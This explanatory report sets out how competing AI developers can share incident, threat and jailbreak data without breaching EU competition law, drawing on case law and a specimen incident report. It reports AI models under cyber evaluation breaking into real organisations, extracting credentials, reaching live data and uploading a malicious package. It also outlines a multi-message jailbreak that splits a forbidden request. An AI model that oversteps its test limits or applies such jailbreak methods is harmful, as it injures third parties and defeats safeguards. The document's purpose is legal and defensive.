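# How competing AI developers can lawfully exchange incident and threat data under EU competition law

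## What AI developers tell each other about incidents and threats, and why competition law applies

Companies that build advanced AI models compete for customers but face the same attackers, the same kinds of misuse and some of the same accidents. Several of them now exchange information about these dangers. EU competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, mainly through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements and looser forms of coordination between firms when these restrict competition. The main guide to Article 101 is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), known as the Horizontal Guidelines because they concern cooperation between firms at the same level of a market. One of the nine chapters covers information exchange and describes safeguards that lower the legal risk,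 such as passing data through an independent trustee, but none is devoted to safety or security information. AI developers therefore have to work out for themselves how rules developed largely around prices and sales volumes apply to a report about a test that went wrong.

### The test break-ins of 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 illustrates the value of such a report. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the tester hides secret information on a machine in a simulated network and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, builds and runs these exercises for several of the largest developers. Some of the exercises mistakenly gave the model's machine access to the real internet. In one scenario, the fictional target company also had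 the same name as a real domain, and some models targeted the real domain.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the damage. It covers break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst, the model Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in a public repository. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta disclosed a break-in of its own in August, and a spokesperson for the testing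 firm Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI is another Irregular customer whose models got out of the test environment.

Google's break-ins came about four months after Anthropic's first. If Anthropic had spotted the January case at the time and sent the other developers a short notice, they could have checked their own tests with Irregular before the spring. But Anthropic did not spot it, and members of an exchange can only share incidents that at least one of them has noticed.

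The dates in July are better evidence. On 21 July OpenAI published an account of a different break-in, at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That account prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations the same day, had identified three break-ins by 24 July, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the relevant developers all received notice in late July. OpenAI's public post thus led Anthropic to find within days what it had overlooked for three months, and the news then apparently reached the other developers through a shared supplier.

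Developers outside that circle waited longer. Google confirmed its cases only on 18 September, and Irregular timed its report, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, to follow its customers' public comments. Anyone running similar tests with a different supplier had to rely on whatever was public by then, which is the practical reason for a private channel.

A useful warning could have been short: the test machines can reach the internet, one fictional company name belongs to a real domain, and recipients should search their transcripts for public network addresses. It could have left out how capable the model was and when its developer planned to release it. A full transcript of the same event would reveal much more, because it shows an unreleased model working for hours. Irregular wants clearer mechanisms for sharing between organisations, and says transcripts and similar forensic evidence should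 be shared only under a framework the parties have set up in advance.

### Incident, threat and vulnerability data

Incident data is information about harm, or a near miss, that an AI system caused or contributed to. It includes what the model did, which safeguard failed and how long the failure went unnoticed. Anthropic's account of its tests is incident data, and so is the record of a run in which a model reached the internet but did not use the access.

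Threat data describes who is misusing models or trying to break into them, what techniques they use, and what traces they leave. Security staff call these traces indicators. An indicator can be a network address, a pattern in the way accounts are opened, or a hashed prompt, which is a prompt that software has turned into a fixed string so that another firm can match it without reading it. One of the models in Irregular's tests, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and Anthropic afterwards sent the registry's team the relevant indicators. Some threat data is public. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Anthropic has regularly published reports on real attempts to exploit its Claude models, along with the methods it used to detect them. Warnings about distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a rival's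 model, are also threat data, though they are more commercial.

Firms handle vulnerability data, which describes exploitable weaknesses, differently from other threat data because a weakness usually has an owner who can repair it. OpenAI (2026) explained that in the Hugging Face case its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores and relays software packages. OpenAI told the vendor. With ordinary software that is often enough, since one vendor can issue one patch for everybody. But a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, may work on several companies' models at once, and each company then has to build its own defence. That gives competitors a reason to talk to each other directly, and competition law applies when they do.

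### Sharing, reporting and response

People use "information sharing" to mean several activities with different legal consequences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them. The Forum is a non-profit through which several large AI developers exchange safety and security information, so it has an interest in how these activities are distinguished, but the distinctions are sound.

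Information sharing is continuous, mostly voluntary and runs in several directions. Participants pass on findings before a specific incident occurs. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority, usually required by law, of an event that meets a defined threshold. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done by the affected firm and any outsiders it needs.

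OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the break-in together, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. This was incident response, and it did not require contact with Google or Anthropic. A confidential report to a regulator does not put competitors in contact either. Information sharing puts competitors in contact by design, and it carries most of the Article 101 risk.

These distinctions are not always clear in practice. A joint response may bring two rivals into the same call, and an authority may pass one developer's report on to others. The European Commission also warns that Article 101 still applies where a law or public authority merely encourages firms to share information, or leaves them discretion over what to share. Firms under a regulatory duty should share only what the regulation requires. Article 101 ceases to apply only where national law compels the anti-competitive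 conduct or leaves no room for competition, so a government's request that AI companies "share more" is not a defence.

Voluntary sharing matters more where the law requires little reporting. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that the United States has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It fears that companies will tell each other less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report, and it considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and other minor events. At a workshop in May 2026, the Forum said that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

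### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed an information-sharing agreement that the Forum calls the first of its kind. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope of the exchange and the legal protections for it. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities or OpenAI published a threat report.

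The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples in training data);
- threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including likely attackers, their routes of attack and technical indicators;
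- "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

There is no separate category for incidents. Members would have to classify the break-ins during Irregular's tests as evidence of a capability of concern or, less plausibly, as a weakness, although the fault lay mainly in a supplier's network settings. Members may interpret the categories broadly, but the wording fits threat data better than incident data, and a near miss with an ordinary cause could easily fit none of them.

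The third category, information about what unreleased models can do, deserves the closest scrutiny under competition law. Developers compete largely on their models' capabilities, so a safety warning about an unreleased model can also tell rivals about a coming product. Sharing jailbreaks raises less concern because they are defects that every developer wants to fix.

The Frontier Model Forum also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, including threat detection, model evaluations, safeguards, incident response plans and safety research, and expressly confines most of them to safety and security purposes. This helps because it obliges each member to keep the material out of commercial decisions. How well the limit works depends on who receives the material inside each company. The Forum writes that the exchange brings together the teams working directly on technical solutions,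 which is somewhat reassuring, but an engineer who builds safeguards may also attend the meeting where the company decides whether a model is ready to launch.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and enhanced safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions in biology and cybersecurity that may serve legitimate or harmful ends. The Forum's May 2026 brief credits the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but gives no example that an outsider could check.

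These publications leave out much about the rules. They include neither the agreement nor the protocols under it, and they give no count of what members have shared. They also do not specify whether a report names the firm it came from, how long recipients may keep it, who checks it for commercial content before it goes out, or what happens when a member sends something outside the scope. The Forum states that its legal and technical infrastructure protects intellectual property and ensures antitrust compliance ("antitrust" is the American term for competition law). That may well be true, but nobody outside the Forum can test the claim without seeing the rules. There are good reasons to keep the jailbreaks secret, but they do not apply to the rules for handling them.

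AI developers also communicate outside the Forum. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed this at a briefing in Washington. Article 101 applies equally to such contacts and to exchanges through a formal body.

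### How Article 101 works

Article 101 applies to "undertakings", meaning any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form or source of funding. It also applies to associations of undertakings, which are bodies through which firms of the same general type coordinate their conduct on the market. A non-profit can be such a body, so the Forum's charitable purpose would not by itself exempt its decisions. The firms must be actual or potential competitors. A company is a potential competitor if it could realistically make the investments needed to enter the market within a short period.

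The next requirement is some form of coordination. An agreement exists when firms have expressed a common will to cooperate, and a signed document such as the Forum's is clearly one. In a concerted practice, firms have no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The European Commission treats one firm's disclosure to another as information exchange even if the second firm shares nothing in return, and it includes indirect exchange through a service provider, a trade association or a common supplier. The rules can therefore cover a warning that one developer gives Irregular and Irregular passes to another.

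A concerted practice has three elements: contact between the firms, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. An authority must in principle prove all three, but the EU courts presume the link. If a firm took part in the concertation and stays active on the market, they presume that it used what it heard in deciding how to behave, unless it proves otherwise. A developer's head of security therefore cannot safely reply that a rival's launch date came up in passing and that everyone ignored it.

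The presumption is harmless when the information has no bearing on commercial conduct. A developer that hears a supplier's test machine has an open route to the internet will use the information to close the route, which is the purpose of the warning. The danger arises when the warning also includes commercial details, such as the news that the model involved will ship a month late. Article 101 concerns the exchange of commercially sensitive information, broadly what a firm would keep from its rivals because it reveals or influences conduct on the market.

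Coordination is lawful unless it restricts competition, either by object or by effect. A restriction by object is conduct so harmful by its nature that an authority need not prove any effect on the market. The standard example is rivals telling each other their future prices, and the EU courts keep the category narrow. A restriction by effect is conduct that lacks this inherent harm but has, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety, innovation or another aspect of competition. Good intentions do not by themselves make an arrangement lawful in either category. To find a restriction by object, the European Commission looks at the arrangement's content, its objectives and its economic and legal context. It may treat the parties' intention as evidence but does not need to prove it.

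An arrangement that restricts competition is still exempt from the ban under Article 101(3) if it produces efficiency gains, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than those gains require, and does not eliminate competition. If it fails any of these conditions, it is automatically void.

No authority routinely approves these exchanges in advance. Until 2004, firms could notify an agreement to the European Commission and ask for an exemption. Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on competition, abolished that system, and firms now assess their own arrangements and bear the risk of being wrong. The Commission wrote the Horizontal Guidelines to help them do so, but cautions against applying them mechanically as a checklist. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may fine a firm that intentionally or negligently infringes Article 101 up to 10% of its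 total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. A company with sales of $100 billion could therefore be fined up to $10 billion. Injured customers and competitors can also sue for damages in national courts.

All six members of the Forum are, or belong to, US companies, and their security teams may well exchange a report without involving anyone in Europe. Article 101 can still apply. It covers coordination that may affect trade between EU countries and restricts competition inside the EU, whatever the firms' nationality. In its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could act against producers from outside the then European Community, including American ones, whom it accused of coordinating the prices they charged customers within it. The deciding factor was where the firms put their coordination into practice. In *Intel*, a 2017 judgment, the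 Court accepted a further ground, that EU competition law also applies to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions or model access in Germany and France will find it hard to argue that coordination with a rival over those products is confined to the US.

### Collusion and foreclosure

Competition authorities fear two harms when rivals exchange information, the more familiar being collusion. The European Commission describes several ways an exchange can lead to collusion or support it. A firm can signal what it would like its competitors to do, or how it will react to them. Firms can form shared expectations about the market and coordinate without ever making an agreement. Firms that already collude can use the data to spot a company about to enter the market and act against it, or to check whether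 any of them is cheating, which they can do with old data as well as new.

AI developers compete on price, capability, release timing and how readily their models answer difficult requests. If each company told the others every month what dangerous abilities it had found in its next model and what restrictions it planned to impose, all of them would soon know roughly when their rivals would launch and how strict they would be. None would need to fear that a rival's product would be more permissive. This would reduce the uncertainty that competition depends on and leave customers with fewer real alternatives, even though some people would welcome it on safety grounds. Exchanging jailbreaks and attackers' network addresses carries far less of this risk, because rivals learn what to defend against and little about what the sender will sell.

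The other harm is foreclosure, which means shutting competitors out of a market or putting them at a serious disadvantage in it. According to the European Commission, an exchange can foreclose rivals when the information is strategically important for competing, the participants cover a significant share of the market, and outsiders cannot get access. The exchange may also cause harm in a neighbouring market. For instance, if participants grant access on opaque or discriminatory terms, other firms, such as a start-up that sells protection against jailbreaks, may find it harder to spot openings for new products.

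The Forum's agreement has some of these features. Its members include several of the largest AI developers, and participation was initially limited to members. A smaller European developer that learns of a new jailbreak months after the Forum's members must either find it unaided or sell a less secure product in the meantime. The Forum has published too little to show whether this is a serious disadvantage, which depends on how much its members share and how quickly the same facts become public. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Wider access eases the foreclosure problem, but it also gives more people working attacks and adds competitors that might receive information they should not have.

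## Which parts of an incident or threat report are commercially sensitive

An AI developer can tell its rivals a great deal about an attack without infringing Article 101, because the rules on information exchange concern commercially sensitive information. But a single report often contains both sensitive and non-sensitive information. An engineer writing up a break-in may record the attacker's network address and the weakness the attacker used, but also the month the next model is due.

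### What counts as commercially sensitive

Under section 6.2.3.1 of the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, information is commercially sensitive if a firm in a competitive market would need to protect it to keep or improve its position. The Commission lists prices, costs, capacity, production, quantities, market shares, customers, plans to enter or leave a market, and any other important element of strategy that genuine competitors would have no incentive to reveal to each other. Incorrect information can also be commercially sensitive, since rivals may act on it as readily as on correct information.

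In a 2026 note for the OECD, *Information Sharing in Competition Policy*, the European Union describes commercially sensitive information as an open-ended category. The note adds that nobody can define in the abstract a level of detail below which information about rivals' future conduct is harmless.

The Commission also lists information that is generally not commercially sensitive, including the general state of an industry, regulatory matters, general non-proprietary technology, and technical or scientific data that has no strategic value and benefits consumers. The most promising entry for AI developers covers technical questions that are not secret and concern the whole industry, such as standards and "health and safety matters".

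That entry covers technical issues that are already non-confidential and relevant to the whole industry. It gives health and safety as an example of such an issue, so its wording does not support a general exemption for safety. Many incident reports meet neither condition. The warning that a testing supplier's machines can reach the internet fits fairly well, because any customer of that supplier could have the same problem. A report that one developer's unreleased model can write working attack code does not fit, however serious the danger. The Commission takes a similar approach to equipment: firms may discuss whether a type of equipment is suitable, but not one company's plans to adopt it. By analogy, AI developers could discuss whether a certain kind of filter stops a certain kind of attack, but not which of them will install it next quarter.

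Public information is usually safe as well, provided the firm had legitimate reasons to publish it and all competitors and customers can easily get it. If the cost of collecting it deters them, the Commission does not treat it as public. Sharing a jailbreak that circulates on open forums, or the documentation that developers publish with a new model, therefore raises little concern. But firms can lose this protection if they exchange the information in more detail or more often than it is published, or add comments about what everyone ought to do. For example, a developer that publishes a yearly count of blocked accounts cannot assume it may send rivals weekly figures for each product.

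### When an exchange is unlawful by object

Under Court of Justice case law, an information exchange is a restriction by object only if it can remove uncertainty between the participants about the timing, extent and details of changes in their market conduct.

The phrase goes back to *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), in which Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court held that a single meeting can be enough to breach competition law, and that the information exchanged need not concern the prices consumers pay. In *Dole* (2015), it took the same approach to banana importers who had discussed the factors behind their prices before setting them for the coming week.

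AI developers would surely defend their exchange by arguing that it does some good. *HSBC* (2023), which concerned banks that traded interest-rate derivatives, bears on that defence. According to the European Commission's summary of the judgment, firms must show benefits that are relevant, specific to the exchange, and significant enough to raise a reasonable doubt about whether it is sufficiently harmful. If they succeed, the authority must examine the exchange's actual or likely effects, and the exchange may still be unlawful.

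Information can be commercially sensitive even if it doesn't concern prices. The Commission lists earlier cases in which the offending information concerned production capacity, commercial strategy, forecasts of demand or sales, or future product characteristics that matter to consumers. For an AI developer, these categories cover planned launches and the abilities of the next model. The nature of the contact is decisive, not its frequency, so a single email with a launch date may be a problem even though a feed that shares attackers' network addresses every minute may be harmless.

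### *Banco BPN*

The leading case on information exchanges with no link to a cartel is *Banco BPN*, decided in July 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), describes how 14 banks in Portugal exchanged information every month between 2002 and 2013 about their home loans, consumer credit and corporate lending. The six largest managed 83% of the country's banking assets in 2013. The banks shared current and future credit spreads (the margin between what a borrower pays and what the money costs the bank) and the risk variables they used to set a spread for each type of customer. They also shared how much each had lent in the previous month, in a breakdown that was not available anywhere else.

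In 2019 the Portuguese Competition Authority fined the banks €225 million in total for exchanging information. It did not allege that they had also fixed prices or divided up customers. Most of the banks argued that nobody could condemn the exchange without examining its effects.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a standalone exchange can restrict competition by object, and that it is enough for the information to be confidential and strategic. In its digest of the judgment, the Court explains that information is strategic if, combined with what the participants already know, it could reveal how one of them intends to compete. Information about current or past events also qualifies if a recipient can infer the sender's future conduct from it with sufficient precision. The lending figures mattered because, although they described the previous month, a bank could combine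 them with other data to work out what a rival would do next.

Under the judgment, AI developers can infringe Article 101 through what they tell each other, even if they have never discussed prices or agreed on anything. A reviewer also has to read each line of a report alongside what competitors already know. For example, if they know that a developer launches a month after a particular safety test, reporting a two-week delay to that test reveals the launch date.

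The judgment also helps developers, because information has to be both confidential and strategic. A working jailbreak is confidential if firms in the market do not already know about it. It is strategic only if rivals can infer from it what the developer will do in the market, and often they cannot. The damage it could do in the wrong hands, which is why security staff call it sensitive, is not part of the Court's test. The meaning of "confidential" is slightly unclear. The Court defines confidential information as information "not already known to any economic operator" in the market, which could mean that a fact stops being confidential once a single rival knows it. LexBlog takes it to mean information that not all operators know, and that is the safer reading for a developer.

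The Court also considered what it calls the objective aims of an exchange. An exchange may be a restriction by object if its form and context can only be explained by an aim contrary to free competition. If the banks did tell each other how they meant to change their spreads, the Court could see no aim other than distorting competition. Sharing a jailbreak report has another obvious explanation, which is that it helps other developers defend against the attack. This doesn't justify including a launch date unless someone can say how a defender would use it. Reviewers could usefully apply the same test to every line of a report.

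Lawyers differ on how much guidance the judgment gives. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Standalone information exchange* (2024) welcomes its clear explanation of "confidential" and "strategic" and finds its treatment of future prices unsurprising. A commentary on Mondaq objects that the Court set no practical criteria and further blurred the line between lawful and unlawful exchanges. Both views are reasonable. The concepts are clear enough, but companies still have to work out for themselves whether a fact is strategic, which depends on the market and on what the recipients already know.

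### What the courts have done since

The Portuguese competition court upheld the €225 million fine in September 2024. Portugal Resident's *Court confirms €225 million fine for ‘banking cartel’* reports that the judge, Mariana Gomes Machado, called the offence very serious. Some of the evidence came from ordinary conversations. Público's *Bancos agiam em circuito fechado* (2024) describes messages in which an employee, just back from holiday, told a counterpart the plans of a mutual savings bank. The next day the counterpart disclosed the position of another bank, BCP, asked how spreads were looking, and suggested continuing by phone. Security engineers at rival AI companies, many of whom know each other, could easily exchange commercial information just as casually.

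The banks still escaped the fines. The Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa's *Nota à imprensa* (2025), a press notice from the Lisbon Court of Appeal, explains that a majority of the judges found the case time-barred. The conduct had ended in March 2013, the law allowed at most ten and a half years, and the reference to the Court of Justice had not suspended the time limit. It had expired in September 2023, or in February 2024 if special Covid-19 rules applied. The Competition Authority told the news agency Lusa (2025) that this did not take away its right to condemn the banks for breaking competition law. In August 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to review the case, and according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) the cancellation of the fines is now final. The Court of Justice's interpretation of Article 101 still binds other national courts that face a similar question.

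EU judges have also upheld findings against banks in two cases involving traders' online chats. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cartel in the European Government Bonds sector* (2025) reports that the General Court, the EU's lower court, largely confirmed the European Commission's decision on government bonds. Several banks have appealed, according to Ferrari and Crofts (2025), *UniCredit, Nomura, others take EU bond-market cartel fines to bloc’s top court*. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the participation of Credit Suisse in an agreement* (2025) describes a similar outcome in foreign-exchange trading, although the judges cut the bank's fine from €83.2 million to €28.9 million because the Commission had made an error in estimating its sales. Both cases show that using an informal chat channel offers no protection, but they add little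 on standalone information exchanges because they also involved collusion.

*Groupama* is a more relevant case. The Romanian competition authority found that nine motor insurers, which together held between 80% and 97% of the market, had coordinated premium increases, mainly through what they told each other at professional association meetings and through press announcements (White & Case, *Competitor information exchanges*). Groupama, which the authority fined about €7.58 million, argued at a hearing in April 2026 that "generic and benign" exchanges did not justify a penalty (Crofts, 2026, *Groupama’s antitrust fight shines light on EU bar for illegal information sharing*).

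In a non-binding opinion of 9 July 2026, Advocate General Rantos advised the Court that the words "timing, extent and details" in *T-Mobile Netherlands* were an example, not a minimum requirement. He considered that even a general discussion can infringe competition law in a concentrated, transparent market whose customers have to buy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Information exchanges* infers that where a market is less concentrated and the products differ, information would typically have to be more specific to raise competition concerns. The Court had not yet ruled when the firm wrote in mid-July.

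Rantos also considered the reason for a discussion. A legitimate purpose does not by itself make an exchange lawful, and a genuine crisis in the industry does not excuse one either. But if one of the insurers' meetings had dealt entirely with debts between them, and rates had come up only as a way to address those debts, it might have counted as a general discussion of the market. A meeting about a jailbreak at which somebody mentions rising computing costs might be treated the same way, but developers would be unwise to rely on that.

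### The effects test and the AI market

An exchange that does not restrict competition by object may still do so by effect. To assess this, the European Commission compares current or likely market conditions with those that would exist without the exchange. A restrictive effect is likely only if the participants cover a sufficiently large share of the market, because otherwise competitors outside the exchange could constrain them. The Commission does not specify a percentage. It also considers how much the exchange adds to what firms already know about each other.

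In a typical case from an OECD table, the Hungarian competition authority found in 2014 that leading suppliers of contact lenses had used a market-research arrangement to exchange recent sales figures, broken down by company and product segment. The figures were not public. The authority treated the exchange as a restriction by effect and imposed a fine of about €257,000.

How much a fact matters depends on the market, and several features of the AI market would worry an authority. Coordination is easier when there are few firms, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models, although an authority might define the market more widely. High barriers to entry protect colluding firms from newcomers, and training such a model requires enormous computing power. The Commission is also more concerned about further exchanges when a market is already transparent. AI developers publish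 their prices and many of their test scores, so launch dates and the abilities of unreleased models are among the few things rivals still have to guess.

Other features of the AI market make collusion harder. Collusion works best when supply and demand are stable and when firms have similar costs and sell similar products. AI companies are growing fast and at different rates, and they sell a changing mixture of chatbots, coding tools and access to models. The Commission accepts that a market with rapid growth and frequent entry may be too unstable for coordination, but adds that firms in such a market may need to exchange information more often to coordinate. This is a problem for AI developers because good defence against attackers requires a fast, continuous channel between rivals, which collusion would also require in a market that changes every few weeks.

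In *Banco BPN*, the Court also took into account that the Portuguese lending market was concentrated and hard to enter. An AI developer could reasonably argue that its own market is much less stable, but that would be a poor reason to leave a launch date in a report.

### A specimen report

Firm A is a fictional AI developer. A criminal group opened 340 accounts and used a jailbreak to make Firm A's current model, Model 4, write malicious software. The group then attacked some of Firm A's customers. While investigating, Firm A found that the jailbreak also works on Model 5, which is still in testing. Firm A's head of security has drafted a report for rival developers.

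In the table, "safe" means that the entry can go to rivals as it stands. "Dangerous" means that Firm A should leave it out.

| Field | Draft entry | Verdict | Reason and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker indicators | 12 network addresses, the naming pattern of the accounts, 60 hashed prompts | Safe | These describe the criminals and not Firm A's business. Check that no innocent customer uses the same addresses. |
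| Attack method | The attacker splits a forbidden request into six messages that look harmless separately | Safe | Rivals learn what to defend against. |
| Affected released model | Model 4, on sale since March | Safe | Anyone can buy access to the model and test it. |
| Affected unreleased model | Model 5 wrote working attack code in seven of ten trials | Dangerous | Rivals learn what a future product can do. Ask them to test their own unreleased models instead. |
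| Root cause | The filter reads each message separately, because reading whole conversations would slow Model 4 by a fifth | Safe if edited | Keep the fault. Cut the reason, which exposes a trade-off between safety and speed. |
| Fix | The filter now reads whole conversations. From January, Firm A will also refuse to analyse malware for users on its cheapest plan | Safe if edited | Keep the completed repair. Cut the January restriction, which is a future product decision. |
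| Customers affected | Two named banks and a hospital group | Dangerous | Customer identities are commercially sensitive. Firm A can warn these customers itself. |
| Cost | €2 million in refunds, and 6% more computing for each query | Dangerous | Costs influence prices, and defenders do not need the figures. |
| Planned release date | Model 5 moves from February to April | Dangerous | This is future market conduct, and no edit would make it harmless. |

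A recipient can still use the edited report to block the accounts, test the six-message trick on its own models and check whether its filter has the same blind spot. If it needs to know whom the attackers tend to target, a general description such as "banks and hospitals" is enough.

The best-supported conclusion is that indicators are unlikely to be commercially sensitive. In the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission considers a case where a brand owner finds someone selling counterfeits on social media. The brand owner gives one platform the seller's name, address, IP address and email, and asks the platforms to share these details so that the seller cannot simply move elsewhere. The Commission concludes that the exchange does not restrict competition by object, given its aim, and that the information is unlikely to be commercially sensitive. It still advises the platforms to document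 what they exchange and suggests non-disclosure agreements.

An attacker who moves from one AI model to another is much like the counterfeiter. The analogy weakens when the suspect might be a legitimate customer. A list of 340 fraudulent accounts is threat data, but a list of every account with unusual usage could include some of Firm A's best customers, whom rivals might like to sell to. Firm A should therefore share only accounts for which it has evidence of abuse. Data protection law applies separately to any personal data in the list.

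The descriptions of the root cause and the fix need the most careful editing. Engineers tend to explain why they built something a certain way, which may expose costs or product priorities, and what they plan to do next, which may reveal a change in the product. A fix is usually harmless to share once it is in place. But Firm A's plan to refuse malware analysis on its cheapest tier is commercially sensitive, because some customers pay for that service. Rivals who know about the restriction in advance can decide whether to match it or try to win those customers.

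If commercially sensitive information is shared anyway, the recipients are also at legal risk because they are presumed to have used it. A recipient can rebut this presumption by stating clearly that it does not want such information or by reporting the disclosure to the authorities. Quietly deleting the email would not be enough, because the recipient's position is judged by how the other participants understand it.

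### Jailbreaks that expose a safeguard

A skilled recipient can learn how a developer's safeguards work from a jailbreak, even though the table treats the attack method as safe. For example, if a request gets through when split into six messages but not three, the recipient can guess how much of a conversation the filter reads. Safeguards are part of a product's quality. Customers want a model that blocks criminals without refusing legitimate requests, and developers compete to provide one.

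A single jailbreak still tends to fall outside the Court's definition of strategic information. Rivals can infer from it that Firm A will try to fix the problem, but they would have expected that anyway. They may also learn something about how the current filter works, but that alone does not show them what Firm A will charge, launch or permit.

A large collection of jailbreaks is harder to assess. Suppose every developer sends the others a monthly file with the success rate of each jailbreak on each of its models. The recipients could see which developers are tightening their safeguards, which are relaxing them to please customers, and how quickly each reacts. After enough months, they could predict the next change. Such files begin to resemble the lending figures in *Banco BPN*, which also covered the recent past.

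Firm A can avoid most of this by sending the prompts without the scores. The European Commission notes that raw data may be less sensitive than processed data, particularly where each party uses its own method to process it. Each developer can run the prompts on its own models and keep the results to itself. The prompts alone are almost as useful for defence, because a recipient needs to know whether its own product is vulnerable.

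Under the effects test, sharing every jailbreak with all competitors at once could also count as harm to innovation, because each developer may have less reason to pay for its own security research and fewer may try to build a distinctly better safeguard. An authority would have to compare this harm with what would happen without the exchange, when attackers could reuse the same jailbreak on one company after another. The objection looks weak for ordinary jailbreaks. It would be stronger if developers also shared complete designs for their safeguards and ended up using the same one.

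### Warnings about unreleased models

The entry about Model 5 is the hardest to judge, because the dangerous ability Firm A may want to warn others about could also be commercially sensitive. If an unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws without help, other developers have good reason to check theirs. But a model that is good at attacking software is probably also good at writing it, and coding tools are an important product. A rival that reads "seven of ten trials" therefore also learns about the competition it will soon face.

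The closest precedent is *Car Emissions*, which the European Commission decided in July 2021. *Qu’est-ce que le « cartel technologique » ?* (Wery, 2021) calls it a "technology cartel". Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The Commission found that they had coordinated on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car could drive between refills, and had exchanged sensitive information about both. This removed each company's uncertainty about whether the others would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The companies settled, so no court reviewed the Commission's reasoning.

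The European Commission now cites the decision as authority for treating an exchange of future product characteristics as a possible restriction by object. It also gives a hypothetical example close to the situation of AI developers. Competitors who face stricter environmental rules may exchange historical information about their existing products to prepare a common lobbying position. If they also exchange information about products in development, they risk reaching an understanding that none of them will sell products greener than the law requires.

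The carmakers' contacts in *Car Emissions* reduced competition on a quality that protected the public, whereas Firm A's warning about Model 5 is meant to help its rivals protect the public better. Firm A could argue, following *HSBC*, that this benefit is specific and significant enough to raise a reasonable doubt about harm, and it might well succeed. But *Banco BPN* shows that an authority does not need to find an agreement like the carmakers', and the warning has most of the features that worried the Court: it concerns one identified firm, it is confidential, and it relates to future competition in a concentrated market. Firm A would therefore have to rely on its justification, which is an uncomfortable position for a firm that wants to stay clearly within the law.

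The carmakers' case also suggests that Firm A would do better to send rivals the test instead of the result. The Commission told the carmakers that some of their technical cooperation raised no concern, including work on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and on quality standards for the fluid. Those subjects did not involve how well each company's cars would perform. Similarly, Firm A can give rivals the ten tasks it set Model 5, explain how to run them safely, and recommend trying them on any model in development, without mentioning that Model 5 exists.

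Rivals may still draw conclusions from the test, since a developer seldom circulates an urgent one for no reason. If only three companies take part, the others can guess which model prompted it. That inference is much vaguer than a score, and it becomes vaguer still if developers routinely circulate such tests, including ones their own models failed. If a test would not convey the danger, Firm A can report the result to a public authority, which is not a competitor. The authority could then issue its own warning without identifying the firm or the model.

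## How aggregation and age make data safer, and what they cost

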